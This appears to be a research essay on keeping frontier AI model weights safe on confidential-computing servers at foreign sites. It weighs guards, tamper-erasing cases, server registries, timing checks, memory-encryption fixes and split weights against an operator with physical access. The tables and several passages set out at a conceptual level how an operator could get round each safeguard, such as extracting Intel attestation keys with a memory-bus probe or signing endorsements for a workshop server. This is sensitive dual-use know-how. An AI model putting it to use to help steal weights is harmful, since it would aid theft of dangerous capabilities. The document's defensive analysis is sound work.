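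Retired processors pose a greater risk than retired memory. A memory module holds only useless ciphertext after shutdown, but a replaced Intel processor keeps the secrets that Intel fused into it, so an attacker could still use it in a workshop to produce a key that signs valid reports. The lab therefore has to destroy or take away every retired processor and GPU, and give up any refund that depends on returning the part.

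Cameras help if the lab owns them and sends the video over its own link. The operator can still cut power to the hall, so the lab would have to assume that a server was opened during any gap in the video. The operator could then interrupt the service whenever it liked, but an interruption wouldn't give it the weights.

A state can order the lab's staff out. Even then, the operator can't fit a probe to a server that is holding the weights, because removing a memory module crashes the machine and destroys the CVM's keys. If the lab stops releasing keys as soon as its staff lose access, the operator has only encrypted disks, unless someone stole a key earlier. Bribery or pressure on the staff is a subtler danger, and so is a secret legal order to the company guarding the servers. The risk of such an order makes a firm from the host country a poor choice. No AI lab has publicly described an arrangement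 like this at a foreign operator's site.

### Sealed cases that erase their keys

Seals cost much less than guards. Numbered tape or a pattern of varnish over the screws lets a trustworthy inspector see that someone opened the case. Seals work well against secret tampering with thousands of machines, because inspectors would notice it by checking a sample. They protect model weights poorly, because opening one server can be enough to steal them, and the lab would learn of the theft only afterward.

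Protecting a secret from physical attack requires a case that responds to tampering. Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, small computers that a manufacturer can wrap in a mesh of fine wires. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a battery-powered circuit then erases the keys. A proposal on Yoshua Bengio's website (2024) would protect AI chips in a similar way. An active mesh modelled on the US standard FIPS 140 would disable the chip if it detected an intrusion.

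An alarm in such a case could not permanently erase an Intel server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which TEE.fail extracted, because the key derives from secrets fixed in the processor. A better design would put a second key in a small module inside the case and have the lab's release service require signatures from both keys. An operator who broke into the case to extract the PCK would set off the alarm, which would erase the second key.

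An eight-GPU server gives off about 10 kilowatts of heat, so coolant pipes or air ducts have to pass through the mesh along with the power and network cables, which complicates the design. If 2 percent of 10,000 servers fail each year, 200 cases also have to go to a workshop that the lab trusts for repair. False alarms are tolerable if the case only erases keys, because the lab can enrol the machine again. If the case permanently disables the chips, a false alarm, such as one caused by dropping the server, would destroy expensive hardware.

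Among systems in service, Apple's goes furthest in guarding against physical attacks. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the servers that run the company's larger AI models, includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access in its threat model. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, seals the case and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data center, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server without one.

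Those servers use Apple's own chips. Apple announced in June 2026 that it was also moving some work to Google's cloud, on machines with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors running TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an inventory of the hardware there but mentions no sealed case or tamper switch. No manufacturer of Nvidia-based servers appears to sell one with an enclosure that erases keys, so a lab that wanted this protection for a frontier model in 2026 would have to commission it.

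An owner with physical possession of the server could still get past the enclosure, given time. According to the summary of a talk at the BSides Las Vegas conference (2025), tamper-evident enclosures have limits against adversaries who can study the hardware for as long as they like. An operator could buy or open several identical cases and practise until it found a way past the mesh before trying one in use. The enclosure makes each attempt slower and more expensive, which helps a good deal when inspectors also visit unannounced.

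### Registries of known servers

A registry can tie the processor identity in an attestation report to a place, and Google now does this for its own cloud. Every Intel server has a Platform Provisioning ID, which appears in the certificate that comes with each TDX report. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the company publishes a record for each of its hosts, with the zone and the date it last provisioned the host's certificates. Google also writes a hash of the virtual machine's project, zone and instance number into the report, so a report from a different virtual machine doesn't match.

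Flashbots, a company that builds TEE-based services for Ethereum, has added the check to its verification software. A single web request shows whether a report came from one of Google's hosts or could have come from a machine in someone's home. Flashbots acknowledges that the result is useful only if one assumes Google is honest and guards its servers well.

Intel has designed a version that any owner can use, called Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes how it works. When an owner installs a server, the server generates a Platform Instance Identity, and the owner signs a statement that this identity belongs to its inventory. The server then includes the identity in its reports, and a verifier checks that it matches the one in the statement.

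*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), Intel's draft standard for these statements, acknowledges that a statement is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it. Intel's tool gives each statement a default life of five years. The standard has no built-in way to cancel a single statement early, but it recommends that signers choose shorter periods.

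Rezabek and colleagues' scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds evidence from a second chip. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software the machine started. The cloud company certifies its TPMs, and the verifier requires evidence from both the TPM and TDX. Both include some of the same fingerprints, so evidence from two different machines doesn't match. Rezabek and colleagues built the scheme on Google's TDX servers. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which can't record software that loads after the virtual machine has started.

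The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies on people to verify hardware. According to zkVerify (2025), one of its members, several members check and sign each entry in a shared registry that nobody can alter alone. The forum post describes witnesses who confirm, processor by processor, that a provider controls the hardware, and expresses doubt that this can scale.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the server | State in 2026 | How the party holding the servers gets round it |
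|---|---|---|---|
| Google's host registry | Google | In use for TDX | Google probes a host that it has listed |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Whoever signs, usually the owner | Draft standard with open-source tools | The owner signs for a server in its workshop |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company and Intel | Prototype on Google's cloud | The company attacks a server that it has certified |
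| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several member organisations | Early, with human witnesses | The operator moves the server after the witnesses leave |

All of these safeguards would stop an operator from using a key stolen from an unregistered machine, but not one stolen from a registered machine, because the forged report then carries the registered identity. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that a colluding operator could carry an endorsed machine out of the building and keep producing valid proofs until the statement expired or someone updated the inventory. The safeguards also assume that the cloud company won't attack its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue than it gained from an attack. That argument is fair for Google, but less so for a foreign operator that signs for its own servers.

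POE lets someone other than the server's owner sign the statement. A lab, or an inspection firm it trusts, could examine each server and sign a statement that lasts 30 days instead of five years. After a repair, the inspector would look for a probe and then watch a factory reset, which gives the server a new identity and makes every statement about the old identity useless. A signing key that the workshop had stolen would then fail the lab's check.

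Inspecting 10,000 servers monthly means about 333 inspections a day. If each took two people 15 minutes, the work would occupy about 21 inspectors every day. The arrangement would cover forged reports and crude interposers, but not a probe that the operator fitted just after an inspection. According to the forum post, nobody has announced an equivalent of POE for AMD's SEV-SNP.

### Timing a server's answers

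A lab can check a server's rough location without trusting any signer. A small computer that the lab places near the data center sends the server a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a server whose reply arrives within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. The proposal on Yoshua Bengio's website mentions satellites as another way to measure such travel times.

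The server also needs time to sign, and that time varies. Every millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 kilometres to the radius within which the server could be, so the method can show that a server is in the right region but not in the right building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach give timing a modest role, which is to detect evidence relayed over a long path.

The equipment is cheap, and the check would stop an operator from answering from another continent with a stolen key. But it wouldn't prevent answers from a workshop across town, or from a thief who signed the replies on an ordinary computer set up next to the lab's timing device.

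### Software that keeps ciphertexts from repeating

Programmers can defeat a ciphertext dictionary by making every write produce different ciphertext. To do this, Intel advises adding random bits, and AMD's 2022 guidance describes the four techniques below.

| Technique | What the program does | Extra memory | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Stores 8 bytes of data beside 8 random bytes, or beside a counter that rises with each write | 100 percent | An observer still sees when and where the program writes |
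| Masking | Combines 128 bytes of data with a new 16-byte random value on each write | 12.5 percent | A small change means rewriting all 128 bytes |
| Moving | Writes each result to a new address | At least one spare copy | Ciphertexts can repeat when the program returns to an old address |
| Aligning | Keeps a short secret within one 16-byte block | Little or none | A secret with few possible values still repeats |

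Padding raises the number of possible ciphertexts for a one-byte secret from 256 to 2<sup>72</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is too many for anyone to build a dictionary. It also doubles the space each secret takes. That would add very little memory to a CVM that holds a few keys, but 500 gigabytes of weights would take up another 500 gigabytes for protection they don't need.

Finding every place where a secret reaches memory is hard. A compiler may copy a value from the processor's registers into memory without the programmer noticing, and cryptographic libraries contain thousands of lines written without this attack in mind. The lab also can't rewrite Intel's Quoting Enclave or Provisioning Certification Enclave, so careful code of its own wouldn't stop the theft of an attestation key. These methods protect the private key that a CVM uses to receive the model key, but they don't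 defend against replay or voltage faults.

A program can also keep a short key out of memory by holding it in the processor's registers, so that it doesn't cross the bus. When the hypervisor interrupts a virtual machine, the processor has to save those registers to memory, but AMD's SEV-SNP can scramble them with a value that changes each time. An AES key fits easily in the registers, but the calculation that sets up an encrypted channel needs much more working space, and the operator would want to watch that step.

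On Google's cloud, Apple separates its keys differently, by holding them in a dedicated CVM that takes no outside input. This protects the keys if someone breaks into the program that handles users' requests. However, the CVM still uses the server's ordinary memory, so a probe on the bus could reach it too.

On Nvidia's current systems, the CVM receives and decrypts the model key. Apart from changes to the lab's own code, a real improvement would be for the GPU to do this itself, so that the key never crosses the bus that TEE.fail tapped.

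### Splitting the weights or the key

A lab could require two parties, such as itself and an outside trustee, to approve every release of the model key. This protects against a corrupt employee at the release service but not against the operator, because both halves of the key must be combined in the CVM before it can decrypt anything.

Encrypting each server's copy of the weights with a different key doesn't help much either, because every copy contains the same model and the operator needs only one key. For the same reason, each additional site makes a leak more likely. If each of ten sites had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent.

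Splitting the weights themselves between two sites is more promising, because a thief at either would get an incomplete model. One site could hold the first half of the model's layers and the other the second half. Intermediate results would have to travel between the sites for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. Abu Dhabi is about 11,400 kilometres from northern Virginia, and light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each round trip would take at least 114 milliseconds. A 500-token reply would take almost a minute longer.

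A second site nearby would remove most of that delay, but one government might then control both sites. The operator could also record the inputs and outputs of the missing layers and use them to train replacements, which may take much less compute than training the whole model.

Secure multi-party computation is a stricter method in which several computers each hold a meaningless share of a secret and calculate jointly, so no single site ever has the weights. The forum post recommends this kind of protection where a government can compel an operator, but warns that it adds delay, reduces throughput and increases network traffic. These drawbacks can be acceptable for a small secret such as a signing key, but running a frontier model this way would be far too slow for a commercial service.

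### Memory encryption that changes with every write

Processor hardware could make the ciphertext of all data change with each write, which AMD asks programmers to do in software for a few secrets. Mixing a counter that rises with each write into the encryption would achieve this and defeat a passive probe like TEE.fail's. Stopping an attacker who writes to memory would also require the tags and integrity tree that Intel dropped from server SGX.

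The counters alone take up memory and can slow down reads. With a 56-bit counter for every 64-byte line, as in the original SGX, a terabyte of protected memory would need about 110 gigabytes of counters. Designers can reduce this to about 16 gigabytes by giving each group of 64 lines one large shared counter and each line its own 7-bit counter, all of which fit in a single 64-byte line. But the processor then has to re-encrypt all 64 lines whenever a small counter runs out, after 128 writes. The processor also needs a counter for each read, so it has to access memory a second time if it doesn't have a recent copy on the chip.

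Protecting only a small region for keys and other changing secrets would add far less overhead. At the original SGX's ratio, fully protecting one gigabyte would take another 256 megabytes, a small fraction of a modern server's memory.

Intel writes in its 2026 paper that a "future implementation may support additional encryption modes", but doesn't name any. AMD said in 2022 that it was investing in hardware improvements, but the feature that followed, Ciphertext Hiding, doesn't cover the memory bus. Since Intel can't update the encryption on existing processors, any fix would mean replacing them, including those at foreign sites.

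Some researchers want to stop depending on Intel and AMD. The forum post describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, which plans open chip designs that don't store the signing key. The chip would regenerate the key from microscopic variations in its silicon. Probing tends to destroy those variations, so the key would be harder to extract, but the memory would still need better encryption. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme.

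### What AI services say about their own physical defences

Companies that sell AI services on confidential computing often make broader claims about its protections than the chip makers do. Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) gives several examples. Meta, which uses SEV-SNP for AI features in WhatsApp, repeated an industry group's claim of protection against "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". Nvidia made a similar claim about people with access to the servers, although its own white papers exclude sophisticated physical attacks. According to the same article, Microsoft describes the protections at length in its marketing without mentioning the exclusion.

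Google claims more physical protection for its own chips than the CPU makers do for theirs. It writes that the trusted nodes in Private AI Compute, its service for handling users' personal data with large models, are "hardened against physical exfiltration of data". Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* also lists custom motherboards as protection against physical attacks. An interposer built for a standard server might not fit such a board, which would slow down an outside thief. But Google designs the boards, so they are not evidence of protection against Google itself.

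Apple's account is the most specific, and its measures on Google's cloud are the closest precedent for protecting weights on someone else's premises. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. It also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised, so a stolen Intel key alone would not let an attacker pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine server. Google's Titan security chip is part of the system. If Google is one of the two vendors, an outsider still needs both keys, but Google already controls one of them. A lab that copied this design should therefore require attestation from at least two vendors other than the host operator.

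Apple also designed its service to protect users, and some of its defences don't carry over to weights. In Apple's original system, each request can go to only a small subset of servers, and the routing equipment doesn't know who sent it, so an attacker who has broken into one server can't target a particular user. But every server running a model holds the same weights, so an attacker seeking them can target any of those servers.

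### Keeping the most valuable weights elsewhere

The remaining option is to keep the weights in the lab's own country and serve foreign customers over the internet, so that no foreign operator holds them. The 114-millisecond round trip that makes a split model too slow is easy to accept here, because it delays only the start of the reply, not each word.

Labs usually host models abroad for reasons other than speed, though. Governments and banks may insist that their data stays in the country, and a lab may need the electricity and chips available at a foreign campus. For customers with such data rules, a lab could host a smaller or older model abroad and keep its newest one at home until rivals catch up. Stolen weights lose value quickly as better models are released, so a delay of several months removes much of the incentive for an expensive physical attack.

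A commercial lab can roughly estimate whether using a site is worth the risk of theft. If a model's weights were worth $1 billion to the lab and the site added a 2 percent chance of theft each year, the expected loss would be $20 million a year, about ten times the cost of guarding one hall. The lab could reasonably use the site if it earned more than $20 million a year there after paying for guards and inspections.

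A lab's own financial loss understates the harm from the theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical systems, because the people harmed would mostly not be its shareholders. The available safeguards are too weak to protect such a model from an operator backed by its government. That government can expel guards, registries are only as trustworthy as their signers, and no GPU server on the market appears to erase its keys when somebody opens it. Until a lab has at least its own staff in the hall and a second signing key that the operator can't extract, it should keep those weights on servers in buildings controlled by the lab or by a government it answers to.
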